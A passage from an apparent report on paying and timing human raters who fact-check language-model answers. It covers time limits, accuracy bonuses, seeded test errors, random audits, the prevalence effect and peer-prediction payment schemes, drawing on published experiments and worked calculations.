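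None of these studies randomly assigned raters to different time limits for checking the factual claims in model answers. Doing so would directly test how much a larger time budget helps.

### How long people take without a limit

Recent studies show how long people take to check answers at their own pace. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 54 online participants to check short answers that a model had apparently extracted from popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. Each participant checked five answers for each of three articles and could consult the full article as a PDF. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but incorrect ones that the researchers had asked the model to produce.

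Participants took 45.8 seconds per answer and judged 85.7% correctly, but accepting every answer would have scored 70%. Recall can be calculated from the published accuracy and the share of answers participants accepted, which was 71.5%. If r is recall (the share of incorrect answers rejected) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers rejected), then accuracy is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3r, and the share accepted is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − r). Solving these equations gives a recall of about 74% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

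Another 54 people saw a model's explanation of each answer instead of the article. They took 25.4 seconds, and their accuracy of 80.8% was not significantly lower. But by the same arithmetic, they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. They accepted 86.5% of all answers, including more of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was much worse at spotting wrong answers.

The 45.8 seconds is a poor guide to a time budget for open-ended fact-checking. Participants judged five answers against one short article, so they could spread the reading time over all five. Niwa and colleagues' raters, who had up to ten web pages for each claim, needed about three minutes. Irons and colleagues also discarded any article that a participant finished in under 30 seconds, and they timed only correct judgments, so we can't tell from their averages whether slow judgments were better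 or worse than fast ones.

People also took longer over political statements. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-point scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Workers who saw full web pages as evidence took 142 seconds per rating (23.67 hours for 600 ratings), and those who saw AI-written summaries of the pages took 123 seconds. In both groups, individual workers matched the experts' rating only 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The scale makes this look worse than it is, because "Mostly False" counts as a miss when the experts chose "False".

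During the 142 seconds per statement, workers had at least ten pages to choose from, but in about 87% of cases they opened only one, which Roitero and colleagues call the minimum amount of work. A buyer who saw only the timings might think that more than two minutes per statement allowed for a fairly thorough check.

### Why slow judgments can be worse

Raters choose how long to spend on each item, and they spend longer on hard ones. Comparing the accuracy of fast and slow judgments in ordinary logs is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment when estimating how much extra time helps.

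Rating logs can show lower accuracy for slower judgments even when extra time helps, because hard claims take longer to check. Suppose a rater spends one minute on each of 50 easy claims and gets 95% right, then spends four minutes on each of 50 hard claims and gets 70% right. A fifth minute on each hard claim might have raised accuracy on those claims to 75%. A manager who read the log as evidence against long checks would cut time from the claims that needed it.

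Comparisons between raters can also overstate the benefit of extra time, because conscientious raters may both take longer and read more carefully. Interruptions make the recorded times less reliable, because a rater who takes a ten-minute phone call while checking a claim appears to have spent those ten minutes on it.

Studies of relevance judging have found no consistent relationship between the time a judgment takes and its accuracy. When Maddalena's workers had no time limit, agreement with the experts was highest for judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds and lower for both the fastest and the slowest. Rahbariasl describes a 2011 study by Wang in which eight students judged documents for legal cases at rates of 13 to 83 an hour. Students took longer on documents that seemed difficult and judged them less accurately, but speed and accuracy had no clear relationship overall. The correlation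 was slightly positive for one topic, negative for another and absent for two more. Parrish and colleagues likewise found no correlation between workers' average time and their accuracy.

Judging time may still be a useful warning. Smucker and Jethani (2012), in *Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error*, treated it as a possible sign that a judgment is wrong. A buyer could therefore sensibly send unusually slow labels for a second look, but the slowness wouldn't show that the rater should have stopped sooner.

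### Overall verdicts and full searches

In the results above, relevance judges did about as well in 15 seconds as in 60, while people checking model output for three minutes missed more than a third of the errors in summaries and accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers about long passages. Much of this apparent conflict probably comes from what each task requires. A relevance judge can stop at the first paragraph that settles whether a document is relevant, but a rater who has to find every error has to check all of the output.

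The search model shows how large this difference can be. Suppose an answer contains four errors, and the rater finds each one independently with probability R(t). The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − R)^4. With the same illustrative values as before, C = 0.8 and τ = 8 minutes, the results are:

| Minutes | Share of the errors found | Chance of finding at least one of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
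| 5 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 57% | 97% |
| 15 | 68% | 99% |
| 30 | 78% | over 99% |

After five minutes the rater has an 84% chance of correctly labelling the answer as containing an error, despite missing nearly two-thirds of the errors in it. If a team needs only one verdict per answer, and bad answers tend to contain several errors, a short limit may be good enough.

This advantage disappears when an answer has only one error, because the chance of finding it in five minutes is 37% whether the team wants a verdict on the whole answer or a label for every claim. As models improve and their bad answers contain fewer errors, short limits should become less adequate even for overall verdicts.

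Assuming independence is optimistic, because a rater who doesn't know the subject may miss all four errors. But the basic contrast doesn't depend on that assumption, and it also explains why relevance experiments are a weak guide to checking every claim in an answer. Proofreading is a closer match because people have to look for every error.

Short time limits do the most damage when an automatic judge labels individual claims. A perfect judge would flag every wrong claim and nothing else. But if the gold labels came from a rater who never raised a false alarm and had five minutes per answer, only 37% of the judge's flags would match those labels, and the other 63% would count as false alarms. With 30 minutes per answer, 78% would match.

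## What experiments on paying for accuracy found

People in the timing experiments often left much of a longer time limit unused, and an accuracy bonus should give them a reason to use it. Bonuses do help people find typos, but in the best test on model-written sentences, a bonus that could double a rater's pay produced almost no overall gain in accuracy.

### A dollar for finding typos

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports the closest test of paying people to find errors in a text. The researchers hired 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words for $0.50. They had inserted 20 common misspellings into each article, and workers gave the line number, the misspelled word and the correct spelling for each one they found.

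Workers learned which bonus they could get only after accepting the job. The researchers randomly assigned them to no bonus, $1 regardless of their work, or $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. They also told half the workers that finding one typo would earn them the $0.50 base payment, which was almost certain because the first typo came before line 3. The other half worked on Mechanical Turk's usual terms, under which a buyer can reject poor work, leaving the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating.

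| Base payment of $0.50 | Bonus | Typos found, compared with the first row | Average pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer can reject the work | None | – | $0.50 |
| Buyer can reject the work | $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| Buyer can reject the work | $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| Guaranteed for one typo | None | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |
| Guaranteed for one typo | $1 for everyone | About the same | $1.50 |

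Finding 1.3 more typos out of 20 is a gain of 6.5 percentage points in recall. Both gains were narrowly statistically significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.042 for the accuracy bonus and 0.036 for the unconditional one). The accuracy bonus cost less than half as much as the unconditional one because only about 47% of workers earned it. Each extra typo found cost about $0.36 with the accuracy bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional one. Ho and colleagues counted only real typos, so their main result doesn't show whether workers also marked more correct words as misspelled.

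Surprisingly, the unconditional dollar led workers to find more typos, even though a worker who will get $1.50 either way gains nothing by reading more carefully. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers weren't sure they would be paid, and that those who feared rejection read more carefully when they had more money to lose. The guarantee of payment supports this explanation, because it reduced the number of typos found both without a bonus and with the unconditional one. It made no significant difference to workers with an accuracy bonus, who had to find far more than one typo anyway.

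### How hard and how large to make the bonus

Ho and colleagues then varied the target for the $1 bonus among 585 new workers. Those who had to find 25% of the typos found by others to earn it caught 1.1 more typos than workers without a bonus. Those who had to find 75% caught 1.2 more, and only this second gain was statistically significant. A target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up.

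Workers did worst when they had to find five typos to earn a bonus. Each article contained 20 typos, so this target was roughly equivalent to finding 25%, but workers given the fixed number found 1.9 fewer typos than those given the percentage, and about 0.8 fewer than those offered no bonus. Judging by the line numbers they reported, they hadn't stopped reading earlier. Workers with the percentage target didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have aimed high to be safe. A buyer who tells raters how many errors will earn the bonus could therefore get less careful work than one who offers no bonus.

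The size of the bonus mattered too. Workers could earn $0.05, $0.50 or $1 for finding 75% of the typos. The $0.05 bonus had little or no effect, and going from $0.50 to $1 added only a little. Across the range, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The experiments on bonus size and on targets ran at the same time and shared two groups of workers, those with no bonus and those offered $1 for finding 75%, so they don't independently confirm that a bonus works.

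### Tasks on which effort makes no difference

The researchers also tried a $1 accuracy bonus on three other tasks. They recorded how long each worker took and, for workers without a bonus, compared that time with the quality of their work.

| Task | Effect of the accuracy bonus | Each extra minute went with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | 1.3 more typos found | 0.42 more typos found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | More correct answers | 0.17 more correct answers |
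| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No significant improvement |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No significant improvement |

On the image task, workers with the accuracy bonus did better than every other group, including one that earned a flat $1.50. This experiment also ruled out gratitude as the reason higher pay helps. Workers who learned of an unconditional dollar after accepting the job did no better than those who knew from the start they would earn $1.50.

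The bonus didn't clearly improve accuracy on either transcription task, for different reasons. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two handwriting samples, the bonus raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.5%, just short of statistical significance. Accented speech left more room, with only 75.4% of words transcribed correctly, but an extra dollar didn't help workers make out words they couldn't otherwise understand. Of the 97 words in the clips, workers with one version of the bonus did better on 52 and workers without it did better on 44, which is close to what chance would produce.

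Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work on effort-responsive tasks, which are tasks people do better when they try harder. They recommend a pilot in which a buyer pays a few workers a fixed amount, plots the time each took against the quality of the work, and considers a bonus only if the slower workers did better.

This test is easy to run, but as with ordinary rating logs, differences in difficulty can hide the benefit of extra time. The proofreading experiment mostly avoids this problem because every article had the same number of typos. But careful people may be both slower and better at spelling, so 0.42 typos per minute probably overstates how many more typos any one worker would find with an extra minute. A more convincing pilot would give every rater the same answers and set the number of minutes at random.

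### The worker's calculation

Ho and colleagues explain their results with a model of a worker who chooses how good a job to do. If q is the quality of the work, its value to the worker is

U(q) = p·Pr(base|q) + b·Pr(bonus|q) − c(q)

The base payment is p and the bonus is b. Pr(base|q) and Pr(bonus|q) are the worker's estimates of the chances of receiving each payment for work of quality q, and c(q) is the time and effort the work takes, less any enjoyment. The worker chooses the quality that maximizes U.

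In the standard economic version of this model, the worker is certain to receive the base payment p whatever the quality of the work, so raising p gives no added reason to be careful. If the chance of receiving it, Pr(base|q), rises with quality, a larger p makes careful work more worthwhile, as it seemed to in the proofreading experiment.

The model also shows when a bonus will change what a worker does. Suppose there are only two options, a quick job and a careful one, and let Δ stand for the careful value minus the quick one. The bonus makes the difference only if

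p·ΔPr(base) < Δc < p·ΔPr(base) + b·ΔPr(bonus)

If the left-hand inequality fails, the worker would have been careful anyway. If the right-hand inequality fails, the bonus is too small, or careful work does too little to improve the chance of earning it. Careful work makes little difference when the target is so easy that quick work also reaches it, or so hard that even careful work usually misses it.

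The earlier example, an answer with eleven claims, takes 33 minutes to check fully and ten to check quickly. For a rater who could otherwise earn $16 an hour, the extra 23 minutes cost $6.13. If the base payment is $4 and careful work raises the chance of receiving it from 95% to 99%, that increase is worth $0.16. The bonus has to make up the remaining $5.97. If careful work also raises the chance of a bonus from 40% to 80%, the bonus must be more than about $15. If the buyer's scoring barely distinguishes careful from quick work, and the chance rises only from 40% to 50%, the bonus must be more than about $60.

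Proofreading was much cheaper to improve. At 0.42 typos per minute, finding 1.3 more takes about three minutes. That time is worth roughly $0.31 at the $6 an hour that Ho and colleagues aimed to pay, so a $1 bonus more than covered it, even for workers who thought they had only a 50% chance of earning it.

### Why other experiments found less

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes for online workers and found little difference in quality. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the schemes tied pay to accuracy, but with a bonus of only $0.03 on a base of $0.30. Of these, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers had a statistically significant effect. The small bonus could explain the result, since a $0.05 bonus also did little for proofreaders. Ho and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which bonuses ranged from four to 32 times the base payment and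 larger ones worked no better. That experiment had no group without a bonus, so even the smallest bonus may already have drawn out as much effort as workers were going to give.

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that workers who were paid more per task did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They suggest that higher pay also raised workers' idea of what their work was worth, so better-paid workers felt no more generously paid than the others did. The payments didn't depend on accuracy, so the study tested only the effect of paying more. Its result conflicts with Ho and colleagues' result for the unconditional dollar, but not with their result for the accuracy bonus. Ho and colleagues think Mason and Watts's instructions may have made it clearer to workers what work was acceptable, which would have removed the fear of rejection.

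The broader record is also mixed. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*. The most common result was that incentives did not change average performance, although higher pay usually made performance less variable. When incentives did help, it was typically on judgment tasks where more effort improved performance. Ho and colleagues took the idea of an effort-responsive task from this review.

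A bonus could fail because it is too small, so it helps to test a very large one. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 university students in Nairobi a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for answering reasoning problems correctly. The larger sum was more than the typical participant's monthly income. In one problem, students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given that 1% of women her age have it and that the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 7.8%, but most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

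Students who could earn $130 took about 40% longer than those who could earn $1.30, so they were evidently trying harder. But on five of the six types of problem, the two groups' error rates were statistically indistinguishable. Between 40% and 90% of the answers were still wrong, depending on the problem. The higher stakes improved performance only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that people can often correct by stopping to think, and the gain was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The 68 researchers whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected an average improvement of 25%.

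Unlike people solving these puzzles, fact-checkers can usually look up what they don't know, so extra effort should help more than it did in Nairobi. But the experiment shows that extra time doesn't prove a bonus has worked. A buyer who saw only that raters had slowed down by 40% would have concluded that the $130 was well spent.

### Bonuses for labelling images and checking tables

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a bonus on a task closer to commercial labelling. They asked 307 online workers to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and say whether a wheelchair user could get in without barriers. Everyone earned £4.50. Half could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right.

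The researchers also varied the instructions. Some workers got specific rules, for example that a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. Others got a less complete version of the rules, and a third group read only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help.

The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, while the time per image rose 27%, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds. The accuracy gain was statistically significant only among workers with the full rules. Their accuracy with the bonus was 86.7% in the paper's results but 87.5% in its abstract. Clearer instructions affected accuracy much more than the bonus did. Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard.

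Some of that advantage arises because the correct labels came from a researcher who had used the full rules. Workers given only the general standard could not have known that a missing handrail made a ramp count as a barrier, whatever the bonus. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how much rules improve judgment, though it clearly illustrates why a bonus needs clear instructions. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), by the same researchers, argues that developers have an economic reason to improve both pay and instructions.

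*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, found that offering a bonus did not improve accuracy. Its 2,784 participants were paid £1.95 to check ten greenhouse gas figures, each shown with the table from a company report that an AI system had supposedly copied it from. The researchers had written the figures and made some of them wrong. Half the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75.

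This was a weak incentive. Someone with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect about £0.08 from it, or 4% of the base payment, which is less generous than the $0.05 that had little effect on Ho and colleagues' proofreaders. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the incentive may have been too weak, or that participants may already have been doing their best. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a bonus that most careful raters could earn.

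The experiment also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a task is effort-responsive. Total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so the task would fail Ho and colleagues' pilot test. But when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, people who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors.

### A bonus for checking model-written sentences

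*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested an accuracy bonus on the kind of fact-checking that gold-label sets depend on. Online raters judged sentences from Gemini's answers and could research them on the web. The bonus experiment used 280 hard sentences, on which the researchers' AI fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Raters who judged at least six sentences and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate.

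Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% with the bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The bonus also slowed raters down. As in Nairobi, people put in more effort but were not much more accurate.

Jain and colleagues also found that the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, which were also harder for people. This evidence is weak because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. Judging from the overall figures, accuracy on the other sentences fell slightly, from about 71% to 70%. If the effect is real, it would be useful to a buyer whose raters miss the same hard errors as the automatic judge.

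The researchers encouraged careful work even without a bonus. They paid by the hour, explained why the checks mattered, and told raters to spend more time on fewer sentences. Raters on a piece rate have much more reason to hurry, so a bonus might change their behaviour more.

The 80% accuracy target may also have made the bonus less attractive than it sounds. In the study's first round, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. If each label has the same independent chance of being right, a rater with 67% accuracy would meet the target on 25 sentences about 12% of the time. A rater who worked harder and reached 73% accuracy would meet it about 30% of the time. The extra effort would therefore raise the expected bonus by only about 18% of an hour's pay.

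Giving raters evidence improved their accuracy more than paying them for accuracy did. In the same round of experiments, raters who saw search results and relevant quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. Adding the bonus didn't raise accuracy further. In a later round, when raters had more experience of the task, unassisted accuracy on the same sentences was 74.1%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. The later group of raters wasn't identical to the earlier one, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. But both results suggest that difficulty finding and interpreting evidence limited raters' accuracy more than a lack of motivation did.

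Other recent trials will not settle whether paying for accuracy improves fact-checking. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports on a trial with 90 annotators, whose bonuses depended on questions with known answers. Their task, however, was to choose the better of two responses, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a trained model was over 90% sure which response was better. A larger trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) with about 3,000 planned participants, varies base pay and bonuses independently. Its tasks include data labelling and probability problems, but the registration does not mention fact-checking.

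### From typos to false claims

A proofreader can recognise a misspelled word by reading it, but a rater checking a date has to know the right one or search for it. Even when the evidence is on the screen, some errors are much harder to see than others. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

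Raters also take longer to find a false claim than proofreaders take to find a typo. Proofreaders who spent three more minutes found about 1.3 more typos. Niwa and colleagues' raters needed three minutes to check one claim, and about one in five claims was wrong, so in three more minutes they would find 0.2 errors on average. By this rough comparison, each extra error takes a rater about six times as long as a proofreader. A bonus that was generous for proofreading could therefore be far too small for fact-checking.

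Proofreading results probably apply better to errors that a rater can find within the answer, such as contradictory dates or a total that doesn't add up. They should also apply fairly well when the buyer supplies a short source to compare with the answer. For claims that need a search, a bonus can help only if raters know how to find good evidence and have time to read it. A rater who already uses all of a short time limit could not do more in response to a bonus.

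## How to score a rater when the truth is mostly unknown

A buyer who pays for accuracy needs correct answers to check the labels against, but one who had them for every claim wouldn't need raters. Ho and colleagues planted the typos in their study, so they could count the ones people found. A team building a gold-label set knows the answers to only a few claims, so it has to score raters on those or compare raters' labels with each other. Comparing labels can be much cheaper because, as *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out, one expert's answer may cost far more than answers from several crowd workers.

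Even when the answers are known, paying raters for the share of claims they label correctly can reward the wrong rater. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong. A rater who finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims scores about 93%, while a rater who accepts every claim scores 95%. The bonus should therefore depend on the errors a rater catches.

### Setting the price of a false alarm

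Suppose the buyer mixes some claims with known answers into the work, without saying which they are. Some are correct and some are seeded errors. The rater earns *a* for flagging a seeded error and loses *p* for flagging a claim the buyer knows to be correct. If the rater thinks a claim has a chance *q* of being wrong, flagging it is worth

qa − (1 − q)p

on average, which is positive when q is greater than p/(a + p). With a = $1 and p = $0.25, a rater who wants to maximise expected pay flags any claim with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If p is $1, the threshold rises to 50%, which means fewer false alarms but lower recall. The buyer shouldn't charge for flags on ordinary claims, because some of those flags will be real errors that the buyer doesn't know about.

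Only the known claims affect pay, so the share of them that are wrong matters. If half are wrong and p is $0.25, a rater who flags everything without reading earns an average of $0.375 per known claim. Raising p to $1 removes this profit, but the rater will still flag too much. Suppose a suspiciously exact figure is four times as common in wrong claims as in correct ones. If 5% of ordinary claims are wrong, an ordinary claim with such a figure has about a 17% chance of being wrong, which is below the 20% threshold for flagging. Among the known claims the chance is 80%, so the rater flags claims with such figures anyway. To keep the 20% threshold for ordinary claims, the buyer would have to charge $4.75 per false alarm.

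The buyer could instead make the known claims wrong about as often as the ordinary ones. But then only one known claim in 20 would test whether the rater can find an error.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose 2% of claims are seeded errors, and checking a claim properly takes one extra unpaid minute. The rater sees one seeded error in every 50 claims on average, so catching each one takes 50 unpaid minutes. At $40 an hour, the bonus for each seeded error caught has to be about $33 to cover that time.

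More generally, the smallest bonus that repays the time is

a = wt/(sΔ)

where w is the value of a minute, t is the number of extra minutes per claim, s is the share of claims that are seeded errors, and Δ is how much checking raises the chance of catching one. The $33 figure assumes that Δ is 1, so checking always catches the error and skipping the check never does. If raters would catch 80% with a check and 30% without, Δ is 0.5 and the bonus doubles to $67. Niwa and colleagues' raters needed three minutes per claim, which would require a $100 bonus even with Δ at 1.

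Seeding 10% of claims instead of 2% cuts the bonus to $6.67. A rater who catches every seeded error still earns an average of $0.67 per claim, so the change doesn't reduce the buyer's total bill, but it makes the rater's income steadier. If the buyer places errors at random in 2% of claims, 36% of batches of 50 will contain none, and a careful rater will earn nothing for the extra work on those batches. But raters spend time on seeded errors, so at 10% about a tenth of their work produces no new labels.

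The bonus costs as much as paying for the extra minute, so the buyer could pay for the minute instead. Raters might not spend that minute checking, so a bonus would still be useful, but it would only have to make checking more attractive than idling. If an extra $0.10 per minute were enough, the bonus at 2% seeding would be $5. Paid time with a modest bonus therefore looks more practical than a large bonus for unpaid work.

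A buyer also needs enough known answers to distinguish careful raters from lucky ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends between a few tens and a hundred. If 2% of claims are seeded errors, a rater would have to check 2,500 claims to see 50 of them, which would take 125 hours at three minutes per claim.

The same paper explains why adding questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. When a bonus depends on passing a test, a longer test measures effort more precisely, so a rater can pass with a smaller safety margin and puts in less effort. If the rater's effort stayed the same, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. Because the rater adjusts, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. Paying for each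 error caught, with no pass mark, would leave raters no point at which they could safely ease off.

### Random audits

A buyer can have an expert recheck a random sample of ordinary claims instead of planting errors. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses such a rule for students who grade each other's work. If a trusted grader checks an item, the student's reward depends on agreeing with that grader. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward. The lowest audit rate that makes effort worthwhile is the cost of the effort divided by how much it raises the expected reward on an audited item. If checking a claim costs a rater $0.67 and raises expected pay on an audited claim by $5, the buyer has to audit about 13% of claims.

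Audits are expensive when errors are rare, because a rater's effort seldom changes the result of an audit. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and a rater earns $5 for each audited label that matches the expert's. A perfect checker then earns only $0.25 more per audited claim than someone who accepts everything, so even auditing every claim wouldn't repay the $0.67. At an audit rate of 13%, the payment for a match would have to be $100. The expert would also spend 19 out of 20 audits on correct claims. The advantage is that the buyer tests raters on real errors instead of artificial ones they might recognise.

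### Rare errors are easier to miss

Raters may miss a larger share of errors simply because errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task from a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People also miss rare types of target more often than common ones. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items of types that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

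More time or money may not stop raters from missing rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones, but prevalence affected performance more than reward did. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

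All of these people were searching images. A rater who looks up every claim has less need to stay alert for something that looks wrong, so the effect should be weaker. But a rater who has just accepted 40 claims in a row may well not look up the next one.

Seeding raises the error rate that raters see, but only slightly at the levels a buyer might use for scoring. If 5% of ordinary claims are wrong and seeded errors make up 2% of all claims, the total error rate is 6.9%. If seeded errors make up 20%, it is 24%.

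Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the heavier level of seeding in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share to 25%, and showed the students where the T was after each added display. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

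*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment closer to commercial labelling, in which people on a medical crowdsourcing platform looked for cancerous white blood cells. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Workers also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback and rewards based on these. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, workers missed fewer cancerous cells than when 20% did, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced.

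Whether heavy seeding raises false alarms probably depends on the task. In Becker and colleagues' study, students almost never mistook an L for a T, however many Ts they expected. Factual claims are often debatable, so raters who expect more errors may flag more correct claims. A buyer who seeds heavily should therefore measure false alarms on claims known to be correct.

### Seeds that raters learn to spot

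Becker and colleagues also had students look for two targets, a T and an O. When every added display contained the same target, students got better at finding that target but not the other. In a third experiment, the researchers added one target four times as often as the other and tracked students' eye movements. Students looked first at letters resembling the common target but didn't look at more letters overall.

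By analogy, a buyer who plants only altered dates as test errors may train raters to check dates. Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study corrected most of the wrong digits without help, so a bonus for finding altered digits would mostly pay people for catching errors they would catch anyway.

Raters may also recognise a planted item by its form. In the trial reported in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, some annotators got test questions that told them which answer to pick, and others got test questions that looked like the rest of the work. Passing the disguised questions better predicted accuracy on the rest of the work. The paper concludes that test questions should have certain answers and look ordinary. Claims with certain answers are often easy, however, so the best items to plant are probably real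 model errors that experts have already confirmed, with each type of error about as common as it is in ordinary answers.

### Paying raters to agree

A buyer who doesn't know any of the answers could give the same claims to two raters and pay them when their labels match. Suppose 20% of claims are wrong, and each rater independently flags 60% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. These raters would agree on about 83% of claims, while two raters who accept every claim without checking would agree on all of them and earn more.

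Paying raters for agreement can also discourage a careful rater from reporting an error. If a rater in this example thinks a claim looks wrong, the chance that the other rater will flag it too is only 46%, so accepting the claim is more likely to produce a match. On a wrong claim, there is a 16% chance that both raters miss the error and get paid, and a 48% chance that only one finds it and neither gets paid.

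Paying raters to match a majority vote isn't necessarily safer. In a laboratory study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. If the students had been paid to match the majority, a student who spotted a cancerous cell would often have lost money.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters for how well their labels predict another rater's labels, not for matching them. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method for product reviews and similar ratings. The buyer treats each label as a forecast of what a second rater will report and scores it with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average.

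In the example above, a flag from one rater implies a 46% chance that the other will flag the claim, and an acceptance implies a 10% chance. One of the rules that Miller and colleagues discuss, the quadratic rule, pays twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two possible outcomes. With one dollar per point, the first rater would earn:

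| First rater's label | Second rater flags | Second rater accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | $0.42 | $0.57 |
| Accept | −$0.61 | $0.98 |

A rater who has found an error in a claim expects $0.50 for flagging the claim and $0.24 for accepting it. One who has found nothing wrong expects $0.82 for accepting the claim and $0.56 for flagging it. An honest report earns more in both cases, provided the other rater is honest. Raters don't have to calculate any probabilities. The buyer can add a fixed amount to every payment to avoid negative ones.

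The buyer encourages effort by multiplying the payments. Here a rater who checks earns an average of $0.77 per claim, and one who accepts everything unread earns $0.72. The difference is about $0.04, so the buyer would have to make the payments about 16 times as large to cover an extra minute of checking worth $0.67. A first rater who accepted a claim would then earn over $25 less if the second rater flagged it than if the second rater also accepted it.

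The buyer also has to know how often raters flag wrong claims and how often they flag correct ones. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these rates from past ratings, but the estimates will be wrong if hasty raters produced those ratings.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the need for these estimates. They pay two raters for agreeing on a claim, then subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they calculate from the raters' labels on other claims. The raters in the example agree on 82.8% of claims and would agree on 73.1% by chance, so each earns about 0.097 points per claim. Raters who accept everything agree 100% of the time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. A point has to be worth about $7 to compensate a rater for the extra minute, or about $23 if only 5% of claims are wrong.

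Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if payments are large enough to cover the effort, it is an equilibrium for every rater to check carefully and report honestly, meaning that no rater gains by changing their behaviour alone. Raters earn no more in any other equilibrium of their model, assuming that careful raters are right more than half the time and can't tell in advance which claims will reward effort.

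### Agreement without checking

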